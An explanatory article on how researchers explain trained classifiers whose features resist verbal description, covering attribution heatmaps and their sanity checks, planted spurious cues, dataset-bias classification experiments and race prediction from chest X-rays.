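# Explaining trained classifiers whose features are hard to put into words

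## What does it mean for a classifier's features to resist description?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. A neural classifier takes the input as a list of numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of every pixel) and passes it through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce a score for each class. Engineers gather examples labelled with the correct class, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until the scores match the labels on most of the examples. The engineers do not write the rule that turns an input into scores. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how such models learn but not what they learn.

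A network learns features, which are patterns in the input that raise or lower the activity of some part of the network. Barez and colleagues describe an early study of these features from 2014, in which Zeiler and Fergus inspected a network for sorting photographs and found edges in its first layers and more intricate patterns in later ones. Many of the intricate patterns, unlike edges, have no name, and some networks sort inputs accurately using features that nobody can describe, including the people who built them. Examples include networks that predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina or a patient's race from an X-ray.

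A property of the input is a *decision feature* of a classifier if changing the property changes the classifier's output. The definition requires a change because the mere presence of a property is weak evidence that the classifier uses it. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that researchers can use a small extra model to read information out of a network's internal activity and still not know whether the network uses that information.

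A feature is *human-statable* if one person can describe it so that another, given only the description, can tell whether an input has it. "Has a beard" qualifies, but "looks suspicious" qualifies only if people who read the phrase pick out the same inputs. A feature that an expert recognises reliably but cannot describe in this way does not qualify. An *explicit rule* is a written procedure that uses human-statable or measurable features to assign a class, for example "if the mean brightness is above 120 and there is a dark ring in the centre, answer A". Measurable features include those that can only be detected with an instrument.

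### Scoring a rule against a classifier

Accuracy means little without the *chance level*, the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% for two equally common classes and 33.3% for three. Many medical studies instead report the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly drawn positive case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. Suppose a model gives two ill patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy patients 0.6 and 0.1. The ill patient has the higher score in three of the four ill–healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ordering is 1.

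Two further quantities compare a rule with the classifier it is supposed to explain. *Fidelity* is how often the rule gives the same answer as the classifier, whether or not that answer is correct. The *share recovered* is the rule's accuracy above chance divided by the classifier's accuracy above chance on the same inputs. For example, if a classifier is right on 90% of inputs, a written rule is right on 70%, and there are two equally common classes, the share recovered is (70 − 50) / (90 − 50), or one half. With three equally common classes, the same accuracies would give (70 − 33.3) / (90 − 33.3), or about 0.65, because guessing would account for less of the rule's success.

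In the two-class case, the classifier gets 10 of 100 inputs wrong and the rule gets 30 wrong. The rule's fidelity depends on how many of those errors fall on the same inputs, so a share of one half does not mean that the rule reproduces half of what the classifier does.

| How the errors overlap | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rule also misses everything the classifier misses | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80% |
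| The errors are independent | 63 | 3 | 34 | 66% |
| The two share no errors | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% |

So the rule disagrees with the classifier on at least a fifth of the inputs and perhaps on two fifths. The middle row shows the result expected if two deciders with these accuracies made their errors independently. Researchers who compare people with networks correct for this chance agreement with a measure called *error consistency*, (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed proportion of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong and p_e is the proportion expected under independence. In the example p_e is 0.66, so even the best case in the table scores only 0.14 / 0.34, or 0.41. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that the measure can never be high for two classifiers whose accuracies differ substantially. A low value may therefore reflect the gap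 in accuracy rather than a difference in features.

Measured agreement between people and image classifiers is low. In *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted pictures, it ranges from 0.15 to 0.45, which is a reason not to assume that a network sorts pictures by the features a person would mention. Similar errors are necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) illustrates this with two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always produce the same output by different steps.

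### Why a feature may resist description

People can see a feature clearly without having a name for it. Zettersten and Lupyan (2020), in *Finding categories through words*, tested how the lack of a name affects learning. Their participants learned to sort circles with three coloured slices into two categories. The colour of one slice always identified the category, so participants could sort by that feature alone. In the first experiment, half of the 50 participants saw colours that English speakers name consistently, and the other half saw colours that they do not. The researchers chose the two sets so that the colours within each were about equally easy to tell apart. Participants with the nameable colours learned better by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01). Six more experiments with colours and shapes also found an advantage for nameable features, with effects from 0.46 to 1.12.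 The smallest effect came from perhaps the best-controlled experiment, in which the hard-to-name shapes were rotated versions of the easy-to-name ones.

Zettersten and Lupyan also made nameability a number, the probability that two speakers drawn at random give the same name:

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of answers and nᵢ the number of times speakers gave the i-th name. If six people out of ten say "red" and four say "pink", D is 0.47. If the other four each use a different word, it drops to 0.33. A later study, *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023), found the effect in both 97 children aged four to six and 90 adults, though it was weaker in the children (0.57 against 1.06). Children who knew more of the difficult colour words also learned the difficult categories better. That result is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a new word can let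 people describe a feature they could already see.

Other features are too subtle for people to perceive. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. A simple classifier was trained to recover how a picture had been processed or taken from those numbers alone. With encoders that had learned from pictures paired with text, it could exceed 80% accuracy at identifying which of six levels of JPEG compression had been used. It also identified which of nine manufacturers had made the camera, where chance is 11.11%. With 95% of each picture masked to hide its subject, accuracy still passed 20% for every encoder of this kind and 30% for some. The traces could also raise or lower accuracy at recognising what the picture showed, depending on whether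 they agreed or conflicted with the class labels. Yet "heavily compressed" is an ordinary phrase and software can measure compression, so an explicit rule can include a feature like this, although nobody could apply the rule by eye.

A classifier may also add up many weak cues, each easy to state. Suppose it chooses between two classes by majority vote over 25 independent cues, each right 60% of the time. The vote is right about 85% of the time, which is 35 points above chance. A single cue recovers 10 of those points (about 29%), and a vote over five cues, which is right 68% of the time, recovers slightly more than half. The sum is hard to describe because a full statement would need 25 clauses, and a real network may weigh thousands of cues that are not independent.

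For other features, a familiar word exists but fits only roughly. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) discuss the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language network whose activity tracked reasonably well whether a text was positive or negative. They expect its pattern to differ systematically from human sentiment, and they propose a separate word for it so that researchers do not stop looking once they have a plausible label. Their position paper takes the difference between human and machine concepts as a premise. They largely grant the objection that existing words suffice because they can always be combined into a longer description. Such a description may exist for any concept, they say, but it may be long and cumbersome. If a person has to apply the description as a rule, its length matters as much as whether it exists.

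### What the classifier uses and what separates the classes

People who ask for an explanation of a classifier may want to know which features the model uses, or they may want to use the model to learn what distinguishes the classes in the world. The answers can differ even when the model is very accurate.

A description can correctly state how two classes differ without describing how a classifier tells them apart. *AttributionLab* (2023) shows this with a model trained on one picture per class. One picture had a rectangle in the centre and another at the top left edge, and the other had a circle in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The model classified both correctly. It also scored 100% on pictures with only the edge object, but only 50%, the chance level, on pictures with only the central one. The classes do differ in whether the central object is a rectangle or a circle,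 but the model did not use that difference.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, worked out the same distinction for Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among features that comes from game theory. Features join a group one at a time, and each gets the average change in the model's output when it joins, over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S^R ∪ i) − v(S^R)]

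M is the number of features, S^R is the set of features added before feature i in the order R, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The dispute is over how to calculate v. An *observational* calculation fills in the unknown features with values typical of cases that share the known ones. An *interventional* calculation fills them in without regard to the known ones. The two agree for a linear model with independent features but differ when features are correlated in the data.

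Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, using US health survey records of 25,535 people. The interventional value for body mass index was zero, because the model never receives it. The observational value was not zero, because body mass index correlates with features that the model does use. Neither result is a mistake. The researchers found the interventional values more useful for people refused a loan, because setting an applicant's features to the average in the order those values gave lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than following the observational values. The observational values did better when the researchers simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000 and tried to identify the 40.

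The gap matters for any attempt to find a rule in *input statistics*, quantities computed over many inputs, such as mean brightness or how often two pixels are bright together. Statistics of inputs and their true labels can reveal what separates the classes, but they cannot by themselves show which of several separating features a given network picked up. Even adding the model's answers may not be enough. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which estimates feature importance from data and predictions alone, acknowledges that an explanation true to the model is unavailable without the ability to query it. Equal predictions also do not establish which features a model uses. Across 93,510 comparisons, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models, could make equivalent predictions that were attributed to different features.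 Learning what a classifier uses requires changing its inputs and observing the output, or examining its internal workings.

### A human precedent: sorting day-old chicks

People, too, make accurate judgements using features they cannot describe. Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males within hours of hatching. Professional sexers do this by glancing at the cloaca, the opening under the tail, and sort around 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that in many cases they claim to have no idea how they decide. One sexer said of a bird, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Bird-watchers use the word "jizz" for the overall look by which they recognise a bird's species when it is too far away for them to see its details.

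Horsey argues that judgements that feel like recognising a whole still rest on separate cues. His main evidence comes from reading, which also feels this way. People asked whether a word names a flower often accept "rows" because it sounds like "rose", so they must be turning letters into sounds without noticing. If he is right, people's failure to report a feature is weak evidence about whether a short description of it exists.

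Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, looked for a feature that distinguishes male from female chicks and can be put into words. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical region on 18 published pictures. He circled the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead. They compared the circled regions and saw that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none of the professionals recalled being taught from simple diagrams. They had learned on live birds, with experts checking the results.

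To test the rule, Biederman and Shiffrar asked 36 students and faculty members with no experience of the task to sort the 18 pictures, nine of each sex. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and said that a male's looks round and full like a ball, while a female's looks pointed or flat. Their average score rose from 60.5% before the instruction to 84% after it. Those who repeated the test without instruction went from 59.0% to 54.1% (the results include 16 people in this group, not 18). Five professionals, who averaged 24 years of full-time work, scored 72% on the same pictures.

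The novices' win over the professionals is less remarkable than it sounds, because the pictures came from articles on rare and difficult types, and a sexer can't squeeze the bead in a still picture and watch it change shape. Nobody tested the novices on live birds. When Biederman and Shiffrar recalculated the scores to reflect how common each type is, the professionals scored 84.1% and the instructed novices 89.8%. The share recovered on the raw scores, as defined above, is 34 / 22, or about 1.5, but only because the pictures handicapped the professionals, whose skill the rule was meant to capture.

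The pattern of errors is more informative than the average accuracy. Across pictures, the novices' accuracy had a correlation of 0.21 with the professionals' before the instruction and 0.82 after it. People who followed the written rule tended to misjudge the same pictures as the experts, which is some evidence that the rule describes what the experts use, and not only how the sexes differ. It isn't proof, because different procedures can produce the same results, as Quicksort and Mergesort do.

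The rule also has a limit, as the professionals' experience shows. They estimated that they took 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy and between two and six years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. Several said they spent the extra years learning all the different "types". Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that sexers recognise the rare birds whose bead shows no clear contour by remembering the particular configuration, using cues that apply only to that type.

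## Do heatmaps show what a classifier has found?

A *heatmap*, also called a saliency or attribution map, is a picture that marks how much each part of an input contributed to a neural classifier's output. It is like the expert chick sexer's circles around the critical region on Biederman and Shiffrar's pictures, which showed where to look but did not give a rule.

### How to compute a heatmap

The simplest method measures how much a class score S would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. This rate of change is the gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ, and the heatmap plots it for every pixel. For a linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂).

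Plain gradients can miss important inputs when a score has reached a ceiling. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + 2x₂) has zero gradient for both inputs at (1, 1), because a small change to either one leaves the output at 1. Yet the output would be 0 if both inputs were 0.

*Integrated gradients* deals with this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline x̄, often an all-black image, to the actual input x:

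IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of (0, 0), the points on the path are (α, α), where the function equals min(1, 3α). The gradients are 1 and 2 until the function reaches its maximum at α = 1/3, and zero afterwards, so x₁ gets a credit of 1/3 and x₂ gets 2/3. The credits add up to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1, a property called *completeness*. The choice of baseline affects the credits because the formula multiplies by the input's distance from it. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero credit, even if the network is responding to its darkness.

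Shapley values, described above, average each feature's contribution over all orders of adding the features. They are also complete but divide the credit differently. If absent inputs count as 0, either input alone brings f to its maximum, so the input added first gets all the credit and each input averages 1/2. An image has too many subsets of pixels to try them all, so programs approximate the values by hiding blocks of pixels.

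*Grad-CAM* uses the network's last convolutional layer, which has many channels. Each channel is a coarse grid showing where the network has detected some learned pattern. The method weights each channel by the gradient of the class score, averaged over that channel. It then adds up the weighted grids, keeps the positive values and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. The resulting map is a smooth patch of colour rather than scattered pixels.

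### A heatmap marks a place, not a property

Heatmaps can fail to show which statistic a classifier uses. For example, one classifier might compute the product of two pixels' brightnesses, x₁x₂, while another computes their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2, where each brightness is between 0 and 1. The product is high only if both pixels are bright. When both pixels are at 1, integrated gradients and Shapley values each give both pixels a credit of 1/2 in both classifiers, so the heatmaps are identical. But if one pixel goes dark, the product falls to 0 and the average only to 1/2.

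Heatmaps of real pictures have the same ambiguity. If a map highlights a bird's breast, the network may be using the breast's colour, feather texture, size or position in the frame. Finding out which requires changing one of these while keeping the others fixed.

Some features have no particular location in an image. The method *SpRAy* clusters many heatmaps so that a person can inspect each group for suspicious patterns. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested it on tissue images from several hospitals, where the overall colour cast was a *confound*, a property that occurs with a class in the data but isn't part of what defines it. SpRAy missed the colour cast and instead grouped the images by a black bar that covered part of a few of them. The bar appeared in only one class, so it was a real clue to the label, but not the main one.

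*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also groups heatmaps into recurring spatial patterns, but then alters the regions those patterns mark to see whether the trained network's performance changes. This can confirm that a region matters, but someone still has to work out which of its features matter.

### Do the maps depend on the network?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a heatmap reflects what a network has learned. In the parameter test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the data test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about the classes, so its maps should differ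 from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. *Guided backpropagation*, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Those maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of its values changed almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Grad-CAM's pass depends on the measure, because its maps scored about as high as those of guided backpropagation on one index of visual similarity.

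*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome depends on the pictures. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to highlight the right one. Guided backpropagation passed this version. In a picture with a single object, a map has little else to highlight, which may explain why the original test found so little change. To reduce noise in the test itself, Hedström and colleagues averaged the comparison over noisy copies of the input in 2024, according to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025).

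Newer heatmap methods still differ on the parameter test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) looks for a set of pixels that is sufficient to preserve the network's output. On 100 images, the regions it selected for trained and fully randomised networks had an overlap of only 0.04, where 1 means identical. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that the maps from its own SplitLRP method hardly changed when the last three layers were randomised, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that explanations of larger networks did not consistently score better on localisation-based measures.

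### What attributions cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit for methods that are complete and *linear*. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's credit depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the common form of Shapley values, SHAP, have both properties. Suppose a user wants to know from a feature's credit whether a small change in the feature would alter the output. For any way of reading the credit,

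specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of correctly identifying models that respond to the feature, and specificity is the guaranteed rate of correctly identifying models that don't. If a way of reading heatmaps has a sensitivity of 80%, its specificity can be at most 20%, which is no better than guessing.

Functions of one variable are enough to show why. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, x and min(1, 2x) both go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires a credit of 1 for each. But at the input, x is rising and min(1, 2x) is flat. A function that rises to 2 and is falling back through 1 at the input also gets the same credit. The credit measures the total change from the baseline, but the user is asking how the function behaves near the input.

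The theorem covers neural networks and any other family of models flexible enough to include such functions, but not linear models. It is a worst-case result, and trained networks might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. But the image tests were about single pixels, and people usually read a heatmap by region, so the experiment doesn't show that the regions are wrong.

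As a remedy, one paper proposes running the model many times on altered inputs. For ten pixels that might hold a watermark, it calculates that about 20,000 runs would detect the model's dependence on them over 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change faster than the input.

When features nearly duplicate one another, as neighbouring pixels often do, equally good models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no full ranking of the features can then be both faithful and stable. Averaging over many trained models makes the ranking more stable, but it then describes the group rather than the classifier being explained.

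### Planting a false cue

Researchers can test heatmaps against a known answer by planting a cue in the training images and checking that the network depends on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by arthritis severity, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as dependent on the cue if adding it to images from other classes changed the prediction to the cued class more than 85% of the time, and required a rate under 10% for a normal network.

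They then compared the heatmaps with an ideal map that marked only the cue. They used a similarity index on which 0.2–0.4 is weak, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The ranges below cover four methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from noisy copies of an image.

| Task | Match to the tag | Match to the blurred background | Match to the tag in a network that ignores it |
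| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bone age | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.47–0.76 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog breed | 0.71–0.88 | 0.29–0.35 | 0.73–0.81 |

The maps located the tag fairly well and the blur badly. The exact gap is uncertain because an appendix gives much higher values for blur on the bone-age task (0.49–0.92), where the measure has a different name. Even a perfect map of the blur would have highlighted the background, so a reader could easily have concluded that the network was using the scenery. The last column shows that the maps also marked the tag when the network did not depend on it, so a bright tag is weak evidence of a problem.

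The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 with no explanation. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible false cues. The only group that rejected these classifiers, with a median of 2, had been given both the warning and TCAV, a different tool that tests for a concept the user supplies.

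*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict and argues, using a different measure, that some methods may detect cues nobody suspected. Later experiments disagree about what heatmaps show when the cue is missing from the image. In an experiment in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every training image of a car had a small white square in its top left corner. On test images without the square, Grad-CAM's peak still fell on that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for plain gradients. But *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a red patch and found that Grad-CAM gave no sign of it on a misclassified sheep that lacked the patch. The paper's own method traces a decision back to regions of the training images, where the patch is visible. The textbook's square was always in the same place, which may be why Grad-CAM still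 highlighted that corner, but a user would see nothing there.

### From many heatmaps to a written rule

A heatmap covers only one input, but a rule has to cover a whole class. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) combines results from several inputs to describe each class learned by a graph neural network, which classifies items using both their features and the links between them. One of its datasets, Cora, contains 2,708 research papers linked by citations and sorted into seven topics, with 1,433 words that a paper may contain as features. For each topic, GRAFT picks ten papers whose representations in the network differ from one another as much as possible and computes integrated gradients for each paper. It averages the size of each word's credit over the ten papers and passes the 15 highest-ranked words to a language model, which writes a short description and revises it once. The description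 for the reinforcement learning topic lists "reward", "policy" and "agent", followed by "state", "action" and "environment".

Sahoo and Mishra tested the ranking by adding an artificial feature present in 95% of one class and 5% of the others. The feature ranked in the top three for that class in all 11 combinations of dataset and network, and first in nine. They acknowledge that counting how often features occur in each class would have found it too.

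Simple counts also did about as well as attributions at finding features that separate the classes, although only the attributions draw on the network. On Cora, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of features turned into a class) classified 49.6% of papers correctly using GRAFT's words and 48.6% using the most frequent words of each class. Across ten datasets, each way of choosing features won five times. The network scored 78.5% on Cora, so if the seven topics were equally common, GRAFT's words would have a share recovered of about 0.55. The regression scored only 46.8% with all 1,433 words, so much of the network's extra accuracy probably comes from the citation links.

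The written descriptions have had a weaker test. Annotators rated their accuracy at 4.4 to 4.8 out of 5 while looking at the class name and top five features, but they did not use the descriptions to classify anything. The language model had also received the class name, so it could probably have written a plausible account of reinforcement learning without the list of words. The study had no control with shuffled features to rule this out. The lists can also change when the network is retrained. On Cora, the average overlap between the top 20 features from different runs ranged from 0.90 for one type of network to 0.21 for another.

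GRAFT works because each column means the same thing in every paper. The column for "reward" always stands for that word, a zero means the word is absent, and the language model can read the column's name. Pixels lack these advantages. The pixel in row 40, column 60 may show a wing in one photograph and sky in the next, so averaging its credit over a class mixes unrelated things. A pixel value of zero means black, not that something is absent, and "row 40, column 60" doesn't tell a language model what the pixel shows. Where every picture has the same layout, as with retinal photographs, an average map can at least point to a part of the body.

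*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses the problem of shifting positions by dividing each picture into meaningful segments and averaging the heatmap within each one. A segment labelled "grass" can be compared across pictures wherever the grass appears, and the label gives a language model a word to use. The paper's tables could reveal planted cues even when only a small fraction of images contained them. But they don't show whether the network is responding to the grass's colour, its texture or how much of the picture it fills.

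## Can the feature be located by removing one kind of information at a time?

Researchers can find out which property of a picture matters, and not just which region, by transforming every training and test picture to keep one kind of information and destroy the rest. For example, they can replace each picture with its outlines or its average colour. They then train the same network from scratch on the transformed pictures and compare its accuracy with that of the network trained on the originals. If accuracy stays high, the remaining information is enough to tell the classes apart.

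A network retrained on pictures with one kind of information removed can succeed by using information that the original network ignored. Suppose every picture in class A has a red tint and a round object, and every picture in class B has a blue tint and a square object. A network that uses only the tint classifies every picture correctly. If a researcher turns the pictures grey and retrains, the new network learns the shapes and also classifies every picture correctly.

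The test can also miss a cue that combines two kinds of information. Suppose class A contains red circles and blue squares, while class B contains red squares and blue circles, all equally often. A network can score 100% given both colour and shape, but only 50% given either one alone.

Researchers can instead show the altered pictures to the original network without retraining it. This tests the classifier that people want to explain, but the pictures are unlike anything in its training data. Its accuracy may therefore fall because the pictures are unfamiliar rather than because they lack a cue the network relied on.

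### Telling image collections apart

Engineers train image networks on huge collections of pictures from the internet. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to tell which of three collections a picture came from. YFCC contains photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp contain pictures with accompanying text from across the web. After training on a million pictures from each collection, the network classified 84.7% of new pictures correctly, compared with 33.3% by chance.

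People find the task hard. Liu and He asked 20 volunteers with a background in machine learning to sort 100 pictures each, and let them browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. Eighteen scored between 40% and 50% and two scored higher, for an average of 45.4%. Their average advantage over guessing was about 24% of the network's. The 14 with experience in computer vision research did no better than the rest. Six volunteers said they had treated people as a sign of YFCC, and three said they had treated white backgrounds as a sign of DataComp. White backgrounds are some help, but all three collections contain pictures of people.

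The network had not just memorised its training pictures. When Liu and He split YFCC at random into three artificial collections, a network could memorise which picture belonged where if there were few enough of them, but it scored only about 33% on new pictures, which is chance. Separating the real collections may not require a very large network. One with about 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%, and its margin above chance was 76% of the larger network's.

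Liu and He also tested whether the network was using traces of how each collection had processed its files. They blurred the pictures, added noise, altered the colours or reduced the resolution, and retrained each time. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%, except that it fell to 68.4% when they shrank the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels. They concluded that such traces were not the main reason for the high accuracy. The results show that a network can do well without many of these traces, but the original network may still have used them.

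Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, applied many more transformations to the same three collections. Their network trained for less time and scored 82.0% on the original pictures. The last column below is calculated with the formula for the share recovered, although a retrained network is not an explicit rule.

| What remains of each picture | Accuracy | Share of accuracy above chance |
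| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 82.0% | 100% |
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2% | 94% |
| Outlines of objects, without names | 73.2% | 82% |
| Estimated depth at each pixel | 73.1% | 82% |
| Coarse structure only, in grey | 70.4% | 76% |
| A map of 150 kinds of thing, such as wall or sky | 69.8% | 75% |
| A caption one paragraph long | 66.1% | 67% |
| A caption one sentence long | 63.8% | 63% |
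| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% | 59% |
| Pixels shuffled in the same order for every picture | 58.5% | 52% |
| Pixels shuffled in a random order | 52.2% | 39% |
| Mean colour | 48.5% | 31% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because the cues overlap. Fine detail alone accounts for 94%, and coarse structure alone for 76%. Mean colour is a useful clue, but networks do almost as well with grey pictures containing only fine detail as with the originals. Cutting a picture into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and rearranging them also had little effect, so a network can classify pictures without their overall layout. These results don't show which cue the original network relied on.

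Zeng and colleagues measured some of the overlap by giving a network two transformed pictures at once. Adding labelled boxes to outlines left accuracy at 73.1%, the same as with outlines alone. But adding randomly shuffled pixels to the boxes raised accuracy from 61.5% to 68.9%, so the colours contributed information the boxes lacked.

The accuracies also depend on how well the network can use the information it receives. On randomly shuffled pixels, the standard network reached 52.2% and another type, ResNet-34, reached 60.8%, even though the two did about equally well on the original pictures. Using ResNet-34 raises the share from 39% to 57%. Format also affects accuracy, as the map of 150 kinds of thing gave 69.8% as a coloured picture and 67.6% as 150 separate yes-or-no layers, although both contain the same labels. Each figure is therefore a lower limit on the accuracy that the remaining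 information makes possible.

### From the surviving information to a description

The captions come closest to a description in words. LLaVA, a language model that can read images, wrote them, and a second network learned to sort them by collection. With the long captions, this network reaches 66.1% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for the original network and 33.3% for chance. It therefore recovers about two thirds of the original network's accuracy above chance, so ordinary words can capture much of the difference between the collections. But the network that sorts the captions is also a trained classifier, so a person who has the captions still lacks a rule for sorting them.

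Another experiment suggests that the captions carry information about what is in the pictures, and not just quirks of wording. Zeng and colleagues used the same text-to-image program to generate pictures from the short captions of all three collections. A network trained on the generated pictures scored 58.1%, compared with 63.8% for the network given the captions directly.

Mean colour gives a simpler rule. It is three numbers per picture, the average amounts of red, green and blue, which anyone with image software can measure. YFCC's pictures are darker on average, so the rule could assign dark pictures to YFCC. CC and DataComp have similar colours, and the network that saw only mean colour often confused them.

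Zeng and colleagues looked for more specific differences by using networks trained on other data to list the objects in each picture. Grad-CAM maps of the original classifier had highlighted objects such as a herd of elephants and a pen. A logistic regression given only the presence or absence of each kind of object was about 52% accurate. Traffic lights, clock towers and telephone poles made it more likely to classify a picture as YFCC, while dolls, rings, vases and websites were typical of the other two datasets. YFCC pictures contained the widest variety of objects and DataComp pictures the narrowest.

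An even simpler rule uses a lookup table. A network assigns each picture to one of ImageNet's object classes, and the rule chooses the collection in which that class is most common. The rule was right 50.4% of the time, five points better than the average volunteer, which gives a share recovered of 35%. The table is long, but a person could use it. The original classifier was also more accurate on object classes that came mostly from one collection. This is some evidence that it depends on objects, although those pictures could share other features too.

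Zeng and colleagues then asked a language model, GPT-4o, to describe the collections. They gave it 120 captions from each, under anonymous labels, and asked for two distinctive patterns per collection. After ten rounds with different captions, the model condensed its answers into five points for each collection:

- YFCC had groups of people, busy public places and calm natural scenes.
- DataComp had single objects or products, often on plain backgrounds.
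- CC had a mixture, including arranged rooms, social events and artistic themes.

Two other language models produced similar lists. As a check, LLaVA labeled the pictures for five of the suggested features, and the features' frequencies differed between datasets as expected. For example, white backgrounds and product displays were most common in DataComp.

This check supports the descriptions as accounts of how the collections differ, but nobody measured how accurately a person or a model could sort pictures using them. GPT-4o classified captions with 52.9% accuracy, but it worked from 360 labelled examples, not from its own lists. "Detailed objects and clothing", one of the points listed for CC, might not help much, because DataComp also contains many detailed pictures of objects.

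### Predicting race from X-rays

People can at least partly see how the image collections differ. Networks that predict a patient's race from an X-ray are harder to explain, because radiologists cannot make this prediction and know of no reliable sign to look for. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three large US collections of chest X-rays to predict the race that patients had reported. The AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.97 and 0.99, and it stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 when they tested the networks on X-rays from a different collection.

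The researchers first tried to predict race without the images, using some differences that a person could state. Body mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, barely above chance, and lists of diagnosed conditions gave at most 0.61. For mammograms, breast density and age together also gave 0.61, while the published version of the study, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, reports 0.81 for a network given the images. Average bone density differs between groups, and denser bones look brighter, so the researchers limited the brightest pixels to 60% intensity and retrained. The AUC was still 0.96 in one collection and 0.94 in another.

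These results make it unlikely that any one of the measurements explains the networks' performance. The networks could still be using a combination of them, like the vote over 25 weak cues described earlier, and Banerjee and colleagues accept that they may be.

Their filtering experiments didn't isolate the cue either. A low-pass filter keeps gradual changes in brightness and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. Networks retrained on low-pass images did well until the images were obviously blurred, and those retrained on high-pass images did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize the images as X-rays. Reducing the resolution to 160 × 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 × 4 pixels the predictions were better than chance.

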